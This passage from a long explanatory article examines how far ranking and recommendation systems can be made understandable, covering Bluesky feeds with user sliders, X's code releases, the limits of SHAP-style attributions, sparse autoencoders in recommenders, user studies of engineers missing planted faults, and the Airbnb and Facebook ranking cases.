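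The inputs are a harder problem. Yahoo's benchmark has up to 700 features, and Yahoo has not disclosed what they mean. Zhuang and colleagues could draw an exact curve for any of them, but an outsider would not know what it described. WEB30K's 136 features have names, but one of the most important is "LMIR.JM (body)", a statistical measure of how well a page's text matches the query. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, so even 136 well-named curves would be hard to understand together. If two features are nearly duplicates, training can also split their joint effect between the two curves in many ways with little change in the scores.

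### A feed with sliders

MySky makes the whole pipeline visible instead of making the model readable. It runs on Bluesky, a social network where anyone can offer a feed for others to use. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) reports that MySky had more than 60,000 daily users when Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University presented it in September 2026.

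The settings panel follows the stages of a feed request. Under "Sources", sliders control how much of the feed's material comes from accounts the user follows, posts those accounts liked, authors and topics the user has liked, and popular posts. In one example the shares are 30, 20, 25 and 25 percent, and raising one lowers the others. Under "Ranking", the user sets weights for how engaging and how constructive a post is, both 0.5 by default, and can adjust the amount of politics. The last part contains penalties for repeated authors and topics.

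Suppose a taunting post scores 0.8 for engaging and 0.2 for constructive, while a thoughtful one scores 0.4 and 0.7. With the default weights of 0.5 each, their totals are 0.50 and 0.55, so the thoughtful post ranks first. If the user raises the weight on engaging to 0.8 and lowers the weight on constructive to 0.2, the totals become 0.68 and 0.46, and the taunting post ranks first. She can predict the direction of this change before she moves a slider. Instagram's topic list gives her no comparable way to see how much a change will matter.

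In *MySky*, an article on the website of AT Protocol, the technology Bluesky is built on, Stray also describes a "Why Am I Seeing This?" panel. It shows where a post came from and how much each part of the ranking contributed to its position. The panel describes the ranking rather than justifying it, because it shows quantities that the system used.

Stray writes that "nothing is opaque or locked in", which fairly describes the weights but not the scores they multiply. The engagement score comes from a two-tower model, a standard design in which one neural network turns the user into an embedding and another does the same for the post. The closer the two embeddings are, the higher the predicted chance of a like, reply or follow. A user can find out that a post came first because its engagement score was 0.9, but not why the model gave it that score.

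The constructive score at least has a definition that people can debate. Stray lists reasoned argument, personal experience, curiosity, respect and a genuine attempt to communicate across differences. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains that anger and strong disagreement can also count as constructive if they help people relate to each other across a divide. But software still determines whether a particular angry post does this. A user who thinks it has scored her friends' posts wrongly can use a slider to lower the weight of the whole score, but this won't change how it scores them. Stray also announced a language model that will score posts against a user's own description of her ideal feed. This would let her steer the feed, but it would also add another score that she can't inspect.

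Outside researchers can inspect more of MySky than its users can. Its code is open, including the code for its engagement models. In *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, Stray (2026) also promises open data within the limits of privacy. Researchers could therefore alter a post and see how its scores change, although running the full system costs thousands of dollars a month.

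Another Bluesky feed, For You, is built around a simple rule. According to For You's *Most Liked Custom Feed on Bluesky*, it finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows her what else they have liked recently. On its "Explain" page, she can enter a post's address and see which of her likes led to it. Willison (2026), in *Serving the For You feed*, reports that around 72,000 people use the feed and that it runs on a gaming PC in its creator's living room.

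The inputs here are as readable as the rule, since each one is a like that the user remembers or can look up. The method has little data on someone who rarely likes anything, and it can't show users why the strangers liked the post. Its popularity is evidence that tens of thousands of people will choose a feed with a simple rule, but it doesn't show that such a feed could satisfy Instagram's users or advertisers.

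### X's published code

X is a test case for whether publishing code makes an otherwise unreadable ranker understandable. The company, then called Twitter, first released parts of its ranking code in 2023. By January 2026 the collection was "hopelessly out of date" (O'Brien, 2026, *Musk says he's going to open-source the new X algorithm next week*), and most of the files appeared unchanged since the first upload, so anyone who relied on them would have been studying a version of the feed that no longer existed.

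That month X's owner, Elon Musk, promised new code within seven days and an update every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* dates the release to January 20 and reports that the transformer was an adaptation of Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI. Users across the political spectrum were complaining at the time that their posts were reaching fewer people. The code was not enough to determine whether they were right, because a post's reach depended on the transformer's predictions and on action weights that X did not publish until August.

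Another release followed on May 15. *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026), an analysis written largely by language models, found only two recorded changes in the repository.

On a four-week schedule, five releases would have been due by then, though X may have overwritten earlier ones. The model included in May was a small sample. *X just open-sourced its algorithm* notes that X withheld the learned parameters of the real one, so outsiders could run the program but not reproduce anyone's feed.

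Since X released the action weights in August, outsiders have been able to criticise what the formula rewards, but they still can't explain the transformer's predictions. In Burrell's terms, X has given up much of its secrecy, and most of the remaining opacity comes from the model itself. X could not easily switch to an additive ranker, because it has removed the hand-engineered features whose effects such a ranker could have shown as curves.

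Companies often object that spammers will exploit whatever they publish. Once authors know how much a copied link is worth, they have a reason to beg for copies or buy them. How much this helps them depends on the ranker's design. X applies its weight to the predicted chance that a reader will copy the link, so fake accounts can't add points just by copying it. They would have to distort the transformer's predictions of what other readers will do. An additive ranker might be easier to exploit, because its curves show an author exactly how much she would gain by changing one feature. A platform could publish its ranking rule and keep its spam filters secret, but users would then have to trust that the filters removed only spam.

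### Where readability matters most

Rudin limits her argument mainly to high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), she and David Carlson count online advertising among the low-stakes uses for which the field developed. Zhuang and colleagues, however, list advertisement targeting alongside bail, loans and medical treatment as a setting that calls for readable rankers.

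Both views are reasonable, because ads differ in how much they matter. A badly chosen suitcase ad wastes a second of someone's time, while a ranker that shows a job advert mostly to men affects who applies. Feeds are harder to classify, because one video rarely matters much, but a rule that orders videos for a billion people may matter a lot. Readable weights would at least let the public argue about what that rule rewards. The case for a fully readable ranker is strongest where a system sorts job applicants or borrowers. Such systems can often work from a modest number of named features, and Rudin expects a readable model to lose little or no accuracy on that kind of data.

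## Do attributions describe the model correctly?

An attribution can be arithmetically right and still give an engineer a false belief about the ranker, because it measures something slightly different from what she wanted to know. Sceptics therefore have a point when they argue that any explanation of an unreadable ranker must be wrong somewhere. Defenders of attribution can also fairly reply that a Shapley value follows from a published formula, and that anyone can check whether the shares add up.

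### Every attribution depends on its baseline

In the toy feed, post A scored 17 points against a baseline with all four features at zero. Suppose an engineer changes the baseline to a post that matches the reader's topic (m = 1) and leaves its other values at zero. The new baseline scores 1, which leaves 16 points to divide. Closeness now gets 6 points in every order, because the baseline already includes the topic match needed for the interaction. Topic match gets nothing, because it is the same in both posts.

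| Feature | Share of A's score, all-zero baseline | Share of A's score, baseline with m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness (c) | 4 | 6 |
| Topic match (m) | 3 | 0 |
| Recency (r) | 0 | 0 |
| Popularity (p) | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 17 | 16 |

Both columns are correct. With the all-zero baseline, the attributions explain why A scores more than an old, unpopular post by a stranger on a topic that bores the reader. Setting m = 1 in the baseline changes that post's topic to one the reader likes. This second comparison is often more useful in a real feed, because the retrieval step has already discarded most posts that don't match the reader's interests.

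If post A lost its topic match, its score would fall from 17 to 12, and post B, with 16, would take first place. But if a dashboard prints "topic match: 0", she may conclude that the ranker ignores the topic.

Many SHAP tools use a sample of real items as the baseline, which averages the answers to many such questions. If half the sample looked like one of the baselines here and half like the other, closeness would get 5 points and topic match 1.5. These are the averages of the two columns, and they don't describe either comparison.

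The baseline can even change an attribution's sign. For example, a video ranker might give points for a clip's length, rising from 0 at zero seconds to 10 at 30 seconds, then falling steadily to 4 at 60 seconds. A 50-second clip gets 6 points. The attribution to its length is +6 with a baseline of zero seconds and −4 with a baseline of 30 seconds. A creator who sees only the +6 might add five seconds to the clip, which would lower its score by a point.

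### What the impossibility theorem proves

The creator's mistake illustrates a general result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers someone who sees only a feature's attribution for one item and wants to know how the model would respond if that feature changed, such as whether a longer clip would score higher, lower or the same.

The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties, including SHAP and integrated gradients. First, the features' shares must add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score. Second, if the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, each feature's share must depend only on its own curve.

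The theorem also requires that the feature can vary around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the person is asking about. The model must come from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the item with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and most methods give the right answer for them.

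One feature is enough to show the idea behind the proof. The clip's attribution must equal the score at 50 seconds minus the score at the baseline. If we keep the curve between 45 and 55 seconds fixed and redraw the rest, we can give the baseline any score. The attribution can then take any value, while the ranker treats a slightly longer clip exactly as before. Two curves with opposite slopes at 50 seconds can also produce the same attribution, so nobody can tell them apart from that number.

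Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on any rule that uses an attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls as the feature increases. The rule's success rate on the rising model it handles worst and its success rate on the falling model it handles worst add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

This is a statement about worst cases, and training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues examined that possibility. For a very simple family of curves with one random coefficient, they proved that the attribution's sign contradicts the slope in 25 to 50 percent of cases. They also trained ten small neural networks on each of eight public datasets, five tabular and three image, and asked whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

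SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. Integrated gradients generally did worse with an all-zero baseline than with a baseline set to each feature's minimum, and Bilodeau and colleagues found no way to tell in advance which baseline would work better.

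None of these networks was a ranker. Production rankers have grown far larger since 2022, so the neural ones should easily have the flexibility the theorem requires.

### Overlapping features

Feeds often measure nearly the same thing twice. Suppose the toy feed records popularity as both likes (p) and views (q), and the two are always equal. Post A has p = q = 1. The table shows three possible popularity terms and, for each, the Shapley values for A against an all-zero baseline.

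| Popularity term | Points for post A | Credit for likes | Credit for views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10p | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5p + 5q | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 60p − 50q | 10 | 60 | −50 |

Each attribution correctly describes its own formula, yet all three rankers would produce the same feed. The data contain no post on which the formulas differ, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one. If retraining replaced 10p with 5p + 5q, a dashboard would show likes as half as important as before, even though every post kept its place in the feed.

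The term 60p − 50q causes another problem because, to calculate the shares, SHAP has to score a post with many likes and no views, which cannot exist. The ranker's training data contained no such posts, and its score for one doesn't affect the feed. But an engineer who sees −50 will probably conclude that the ranker penalises popular posts for their views. RankingSHAP's background data can cause the same problem.

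A variant called conditional SHAP fills in a missing value with one that fits the known values, so a post with many likes also gets many views. This avoids impossible posts, but it gives views half the credit even when the ranker uses 10p and does not use views. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Merrick and Taly (2020) and Janzing and colleagues (2020), who show that this variant can give large attributions to irrelevant features.

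Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no method can always produce a ranking of features that is faithful to the model, stable when someone retrains the model, and complete, meaning it has no ties. If likes and views are interchangeable, one good model may rely more on likes and another on views. A faithful ranking without ties has to put likes first for one model and views first for the other, so it cannot be stable.

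The proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68 percent of them.

The type of model affects how unevenly credit is split between near-duplicate features. In an idealised version of boosted decision trees, a common design in search, the favoured feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the credit of its near-duplicate, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, it gets about five times as much. In random forests, which train their trees independently, the gap shrinks as the number of trees increases.

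Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models. The order of two features then flips less than 1 percent of the time, and interchangeable features are tied. This is practical for a small model. A company whose ad ranker has a trillion parameters is unlikely to train 25 copies to explain one of them, and the average would describe what the copies have in common rather than the ranker it actually uses.

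### A faithful attribution can miss the fault

An attribution may describe a ranker perfectly without showing that the ranker's predictions have become worthless. Taly and Sato give an abstract example in their article on Google's monitoring service, using the logical operation XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

The example might arise in a feed whose viewers like lively videos by day and calm ones at night, so they like a video if exactly one of "lively" and "night" is true. The company trains its ranker only on daytime data, half of it lively videos and half calm. The ranker learns to predict a like for every lively video and ignores the time, because it never varied in the training data. The company then uses the ranker at night.

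| Time | Video | Prediction | Viewer's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Lively | Like | Like |
| Day | Calm | No like | No like |
| Night | Lively | Like | No like |
| Night | Calm | No like | Like |

Accuracy falls from 100 percent to 0, but no attribution changes. Half of the videos are still lively and the ranker treats them as before, so liveliness keeps its attribution. Time of day correctly has an attribution of zero in both periods, because the ranker doesn't use it.

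A tool that monitors the feature's values would detect the change at once, since every example has switched from day to night. But neither kind of monitoring would reveal the fault if the company had served night-time viewers from the start and compared each night only with the one before. To find it, engineers would have to compare predictions with what viewers did.

### When methods disagree

Engineers often run several attribution methods on one prediction and would be reassured if the results agreed. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these tools at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. The data scientists cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down. Almost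 all thought the attribution values could not be compared between methods.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, on models that classify tabular data, text and images. One model was a neural network trained on data from COMPAS, the arrest-risk software. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of features by importance were negatively correlated for several people in the data.

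For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of explanation methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on which patches of an image mattered, with a correlation of 0.90. Methods tended to disagree more with more features and more complex models, which is discouraging for rankers, although the study didn't test any.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. For the 50-second clip, a plain gradient gives −0.2 points per second and integrated gradients from zero seconds give +6, and both are right because they measure different things. Heuss and colleagues blame part of the confusion on vague definitions, because methods that disagree often use different, unstated notions of importance. An engineer who knows which notion she needs can ignore the methods that use another.

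Few practitioners seem to choose in this way. Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. When KernelSHAP was one of the two, people chose it 67 percent of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. People who choose by intuition favor plausible explanations, and they will tend to reject a faithful one whenever the model has learned something odd.

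Fourteen of the participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven settled them with personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and only two tried to measure which explanation was more faithful.

A later paper, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more, by an amount engineers can adjust. That would be convenient, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. SHAP and integrated gradients, for example, would both mislead about the clip's length if they both used zero seconds as the baseline.

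### Narrow questions with direct answers

Much of the case for attribution still holds despite these results. If an engineer sets post A's closeness to zero, ranks the posts again and sees A drop to second place, she has learned a fact about the ranker. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply because she ran the ranker on the input she was asking about instead of inferring its behaviour from a summary.

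Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. Suppose the question is whether changing a feature by up to 5 percent can move the output by at least 1 percent, in a model whose output never changes faster than its input. For one feature, their formula gives a 92 percent chance of detecting such an effect with five runs. For ten features that may act together, they estimate that about 20,000 runs are needed, and the number grows exponentially as features are added.

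Meta's root-cause system is close to the ideal case for attributions. Its engineers use them only to check whether a feature's effect has changed since yesterday. The baseline values also appeared in the model's training data, so the ablated inputs are less unrealistic than a post with likes but no views.

Ablation still gives too little credit to features that can stand in for each other. An engineer can check for this by removing likes and views together, but only if she already suspects the problem. The drop to second place also shows only what closeness did for one post, against one baseline and one set of competitors, so it doesn't support the broader claim that the ranker gives the most weight to friends. Sceptics are right that dashboards encourage such claims, though engineers can do useful work without making them, as defenders argue.

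### Reading the ranker's internals

Ablation treats the ranker as a sealed box. Since 2025, several teams have tried to open it with sparse autoencoders, a tool that researchers first used widely on language models. An embedding is hard to read partly because each of its numbers helps to represent many things at once. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the embedding as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the embedding from that list. In a common version, training minimises:

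loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ hᵢ

Here x is the original embedding, x̂ is the rebuilt one, and the hᵢ are the numbers in the long list, none of which can be negative. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, the second rewards leaving most of the list at zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Each number in the list is an internal feature. Researchers name each feature by looking at what activates it, such as horror films.

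The name given to an internal feature may be plausible without being correct. The better test is to change the feature, rebuild the embedding, run the ranker and check whether the recommendations change as they should if the name is correct.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a film recommender, a transformer with three layers and embeddings of 64 numbers. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 internal features and no genre labels. The best feature for each genre correlated with it at 0.44 on average, compared with 0.20 for the best of the original 64 numbers. Other features responded to the *Star Wars* series, Japanese anime or films from the 1980s.

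Raising the science fiction feature to a very high value filled one user's top ten with science fiction, and setting it to a negative value removed the genre from another user's list. Across all test users, the share of each of five genres rose steadily with the value of its internal feature. Moderate changes usually reduced the recommender's accuracy by less than 10 percent, but extreme ones could reduce it much more.

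Klenitskiy and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier to find each genre in the embeddings, and it steered the recommendations about as well as the autoencoder did. The autoencoder's advantage is therefore that it can find patterns nobody has labeled.

Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026), in *From Insight to Intervention*, looked for internal features that represent popularity. They invented some users who had chosen only popular items and others who had chosen only obscure ones, then compared which features responded to each group. As predicted, weakening the features linked to popular items spread recommendations over more of the catalogue, and weakening those linked to obscure items concentrated them on less of it.

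Ahmadov and Mansoury also applied the same adjustments to randomly chosen internal features. In one comparison on film data, the targeted edits put 57 percent of films into at least five users' lists, compared with 48 percent for the random edits. But on restaurant data from Yelp, random edits did slightly better under the strictest rule for selecting features. Steering in the expected direction is therefore weak evidence unless researchers also show that random edits have less effect.

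Two other teams steered simpler recommenders. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) analysed Amazon fashion products whose embeddings had only 20 numbers each. When they edited internal features linked to women's products, the gender mix of the recommendations shifted while most of the items stayed in place. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) inserts a sparse autoencoder into the middle of a recommender that learns only from what people chose, and uses it to steer recommendations in a desired direction.

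Readable features can also be part of the recommender from the start. In *The Vocabulary Is Already Here*, Luo, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe each product with a few of the 24,576 internal features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. These features already had labels. The recommender predicts the features of the next product a person will choose, and the difference between two products' scores is an exact sum of contributions from named features. One feature concerns ammunition and weapons. It appears in the short descriptions of 78 products, and 77 of them match a word list for hunting and shooting.

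When Luo and colleagues strengthened this feature in the histories of 332 users, the share of top-ten places held by products with the feature was 1.4 percentage points higher than after control edits. The effect was in the right direction but small, and other features responded differently. The design makes each product's description readable, but a transformer still predicts which features a user will want. A user could learn that a Lego feature put one toy above another, but not why the transformer predicted she would want Lego.

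The work closest to industrial use comes from Recombee, which supplies recommendation software. In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, Vančura and Alves (2026) modified one of the company's production-grade models to learn embeddings that are mostly zeros. This made the embeddings up to ten times smaller with no loss of accuracy, and the remaining numbers sorted products into interpretable groups. If this holds for larger models, companies would not have to choose between accuracy and readable embeddings.

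The steering results may not carry over to a large feed. The film recommender's 64-number embeddings are tiny compared with the almost one terabyte of embeddings in Meta's ad ranker. Many feeds also find candidates by matching a user's embedding with an item's, and *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that relevance then comes from the match, not from either embedding alone. So a label for what an item's embedding contains isn't enough to predict how well it will match a particular user's.

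*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research on AI models in general, warns that such explanations are often incomplete and that an edit that works on one model may fail on another. When someone changes one part of a network, other parts can compensate. On a ranker that takes in new data every minute, engineers would have to keep checking that the internal feature labelled "science fiction" still affects how science fiction is ranked.

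## Do engineers draw correct conclusions from these tools?

An engineer can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct attribution if she misreads it, trusts it too readily or looks at the wrong examples. Researchers have measured how often this happens by giving people explanations of models with known faults and counting how many faults they find. The main experiments used income data, apartment prices, photographs and fraud cases instead of feeds, so their results should be compared with what ranking teams report from their own work.

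### Planted faults in census data

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues asked six data scientists what goes wrong in their daily work, then planted those problems in US census data. The data recorded whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven practitioners at a large technology company explored the data and a model trained on it. Six saw the curves of a generalised additive model, and five saw SHAP charts for a similarly accurate model built from decision trees.

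To create one fault, the researchers replaced the ages of 10 percent of the high earners with 38, the average age, as careless handling of missing values might do. The model learned that 38-year-olds earn unusually well, and the displays correctly showed a spike at that age. Participants should have concluded that something had gone wrong with the data. One instead said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

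| Planted problem | Participants who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded in two overlapping features | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Data from 1994, possibly out of date | 10 |
| Too few wrong predictions to show how to improve the model | 8 |

Kaur and colleagues scored generously, counting any sign of confusion or suspicion as a detection. Participants could suspect that data from 1994 was old without looking at a chart. For the four faults hidden in the features, they made only 11 of 44 possible detections. Yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

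In a follow-up survey of 197 practitioners, some saw charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared at the top. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and rated it about as ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants leaned towards deploying the model. Only 5.6 percent could accurately describe what the score on a chart for a single prediction measured, and more than half did not understand it at all.

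People read the additive model's charts more accurately and with less mental effort than the SHAP charts. This supports the sceptics' preference for readable models, although the two tools also draw their charts differently. Participants with more experience of machine learning made fewer reading errors and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

Most participants did not know the data well. An engineer who works with the same features every week might be quicker to question a spike at 38. But a production ranker can have thousands of features, and no engineer knows them all.

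A newer experiment, reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Participants saw a model's risk score, either alone or with one of eight versions of Shapley values, and decided whether the case was risky. Here too, explanations consistently made people more confident, but no version improved their performance. Standard measures of an explanation's faithfulness also did not predict whether people would find it clear or useful.

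These analysts were judging individual cases, while engineers use attributions to find faults in a model. The result is still a warning to companies that judge their dashboards by how confident engineers feel after using them.

Clearer wording may solve part of the problem. *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability* (2025) tested a chatbot that turns SHAP charts into text, because people with little experience struggled to read the charts. The study reports that these people could understand the chatbot's version. But even when an explanation is easy to understand and true of the model, such as "being 38 raises the predicted income", the reader still needs to question the data.

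### A clear formula can hide a mistake

If people misread explanations of complex models, they might reason better with a simple model whose formula they can see. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the first experiment, the model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its formula or did not. Everyone saw the same apartments and model predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

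People who saw the formula of a two-feature model for apartment prices were the best at predicting the model's output. But they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with a hidden formula, and they were less likely to correct a bad prediction. The two-feature formula added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment added $700,000 to the predicted price. People who could see this formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not.

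Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the unusual apartment. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and their results were similar whether the formula was visible or hidden. In the fourth, seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the model's mistake, but a warning that the apartment was unusual removed the difference. An engineering team could likewise ask engineers to write down a suspected cause before they open a dashboard, and mark unusual examples.

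People shown the eight-feature formula were the worst at predicting the model's output in the first two experiments. Rankers usually use far more than eight features, so readable rankers could easily have the same problem.

The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment after reading the formula and seeing that it valued bathrooms too highly. They note that such a weakness would have been harder to find in a model they could not read. A readable formula can therefore distract people who are using a model to make decisions but help people who are looking for its faults. Engineers more often look for faults, so the experiment is weaker evidence against readable rankers than it first appears.

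### False cues that nobody suspects

A model sometimes relies on a cue that has no real connection to its task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately created this fault in image models. For one model, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, and the model learned to use the tag to estimate bone age. Other models learned to rely on a stripe or a blurred background.

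Attribution maps usually highlighted the tag when an X-ray contained it. But an engineer who does not suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one, where the maps cannot reveal the problem. The maps were much less useful for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. They also tended to highlight the tag in models that did not rely on it, so a highlighted tag does not prove that a model is using it.

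Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1, "definitely not", to 5, "definitely". The researchers warned one group about possible false cues and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings for models that relied on a false cue:

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
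|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 |

The explanations made people more cautious, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant still did not reject the faulty model. People who saw influential training images without a warning also gave a healthy model a median rating of 3, so their caution was not a response to the fault. Only people who had been warned and were shown how important named concepts were to the model rejected the faulty one. That method tests concepts chosen in advance, so someone must already suspect the right one.

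A feed could have the same fault. Suppose one popular account puts a small logo on all its videos, and the ranker learns to favour any video with that logo. An engineer might check attributions for a hundred videos without the logo and find nothing strange. To find the fault, she would need to examine a video with the logo or think of testing for logos.

Researchers disagree about how far the result extends. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown false cues, and proposes a way to measure how well each type of explanation reveals them. The experiment with people matters because an engineer may overlook the necessary information even when an explanation contains it.

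*Feature salience* (2026) argues that attribution maps respond to how much something stands out, whether or not it helps with the task. This casts doubt on a well-known success from 2019, which led many people to conclude that such maps reveal what a model has learned. A map for a model that distinguished horses from cars highlighted a photographer's watermark, and researchers found that the watermark was linked to one of the two classes. If the paper is right, the map gave the researchers a useful lead, but they needed to check the data before drawing a conclusion from it.

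### Airbnb's three wrong turns on price

Airbnb's search team lost its main analysis tool, partial dependence plots, when it replaced decision trees with a neural network. These plots set one feature to a series of values across many listings and show the average score at each value. Haldar and colleagues report that, with the network, studying one feature at a time this way only caused confusion.

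They then tried to divide the network's score among its inputs, but many of its units turn any negative total into zero. If one input adds 3 and another subtracts 5, such a unit outputs 0, and there is no obvious way to divide that zero between the two inputs. Shapley values and integrated gradients can divide it, but the result depends on the choice of baseline.

The team had more success with simpler checks. It plotted the values of each feature and looked for spikes, because most features without errors have a smooth distribution. From spikes in the price plot, the team found currency errors and stays of more than 28 days for which the software had logged the monthly price instead of the daily one. The team also used TopBot to compare high- and low-ranked listings. Unlike shuffling, this did not create impossible homes, but it showed only what tends to rank highly. Cheap homes, for example,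 might rank highly because of their price or because of something else they share.

Two years later, the team still did not know how the network used price. Haldar, Ramanathan and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Deep Learning For Airbnb Search*, describe what followed. Guests tended to book homes that cost less than the median search result, so the team suspected that the ranker should favour cheap homes more strongly. It tried three designs based on this idea before finding a better explanation, and tested each design on live users:

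| Change to the ranker | Average price of results | Bookings |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, readable curve for price | −5.7% | −1.5% |
| A network in which a higher price always lowers the score | Similar to the first design | −1.6% |
| Extra training to put cheaper homes first | −3.3% | −0.67% |
| A network that estimates the ideal home for each search | −2.3% | +0.6% |

The first design let engineers plot exactly how price affected the score. But price could no longer interact with other features, such as location, and the team thinks this is why bookings fell. This is a rare measurement of how much making a commercial ranker readable can reduce bookings, although it covers only one feature and one design.

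After three failures, the team stopped looking for a general rule about price and examined one search at a time. For each listing in the results, it varied the price, kept the other features fixed and plotted the listing's score against price. The curves showed that the original ranker already preferred cheaper homes.

A partial dependence plot had instead shown a gentle, straight slope, which suggested that price mattered only a little. Averaging can create this impression. Suppose three listings each lose 6 points when their price passes a threshold of $80 for a small room, $200 for a flat and $400 for a villa. The average falls by only 2 points at each threshold, so it declines gently even though price strongly affects every listing.

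The team then compared cities and found that guests' preference for cheaper homes was strongest in less popular destinations. It concluded that the ranker was applying the tastes of guests in the busiest cities everywhere. To address this, the fourth design estimated the ideal home for each search and measured how much each listing differed from it. Bookings rose and, as the team expected, the scores of high-quality listings now peaked at particular prices.

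Haldar and colleagues say that none of their analysis is "hard evidence" that the network works as they intended. They later corrected for the extra bookings that listings get simply by appearing near the top. Revenue rose by 1.8 percent, and they concluded that earlier models had overestimated how much guests preferred low prices.

The separate curves corrected a false belief that the average plot had encouraged, which supports asking narrow questions. But the team learned from live experiments that its first three designs were wrong. A company that relied on plots alone could have kept a design that reduced bookings because the theory behind it was convincing.

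### Facebook's ranking fault

In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed, according to an internal report described in The Verge's *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media* (March 2022). The feed was supposed to suppress dubious posts that outside fact-checkers had reviewed, but it was distributing them more widely, raising views by as much as 30 percent worldwide. The engineers could not find the root cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned repeatedly until they fixed the fault on March 11, 2022.

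The bug dated from 2019, according to Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022), so about two years passed before anyone noticed its effects.

The internal report called the episode a "massive ranking failure" that exposed up to half of all News Feed views to "integrity risks" over six months. This does not mean half of the views were of harmful posts. Arab News' *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* quotes a Meta spokesman as saying that The Verge "vastly overstated" the bug and that it had "no meaningful, long-term impact on problematic content".

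Meta said it had traced the cause to a software bug, but this does not explain why the search took months. The search was probably difficult partly because the effects came and went. A tool that compares today's feature importance with yesterday's will show little change if both days fall within a surge or both fall between surges.

Engineers may also miss failures that occur outside the ranker, because platforms often demote posts after the ranker has scored them. Suppose the ranker gives a false post a score of 0.20 and a later rule should halve it. If the rule fails, the post keeps its 0.20, but the ranker's attributions are the same whether or not the rule works. If Facebook's bug was in such a rule, an attribution dashboard would have shown nothing wrong with the ranker. A debugging console could have shown the missing demotion, but only if an engineer had traced an affected post during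 a surge.

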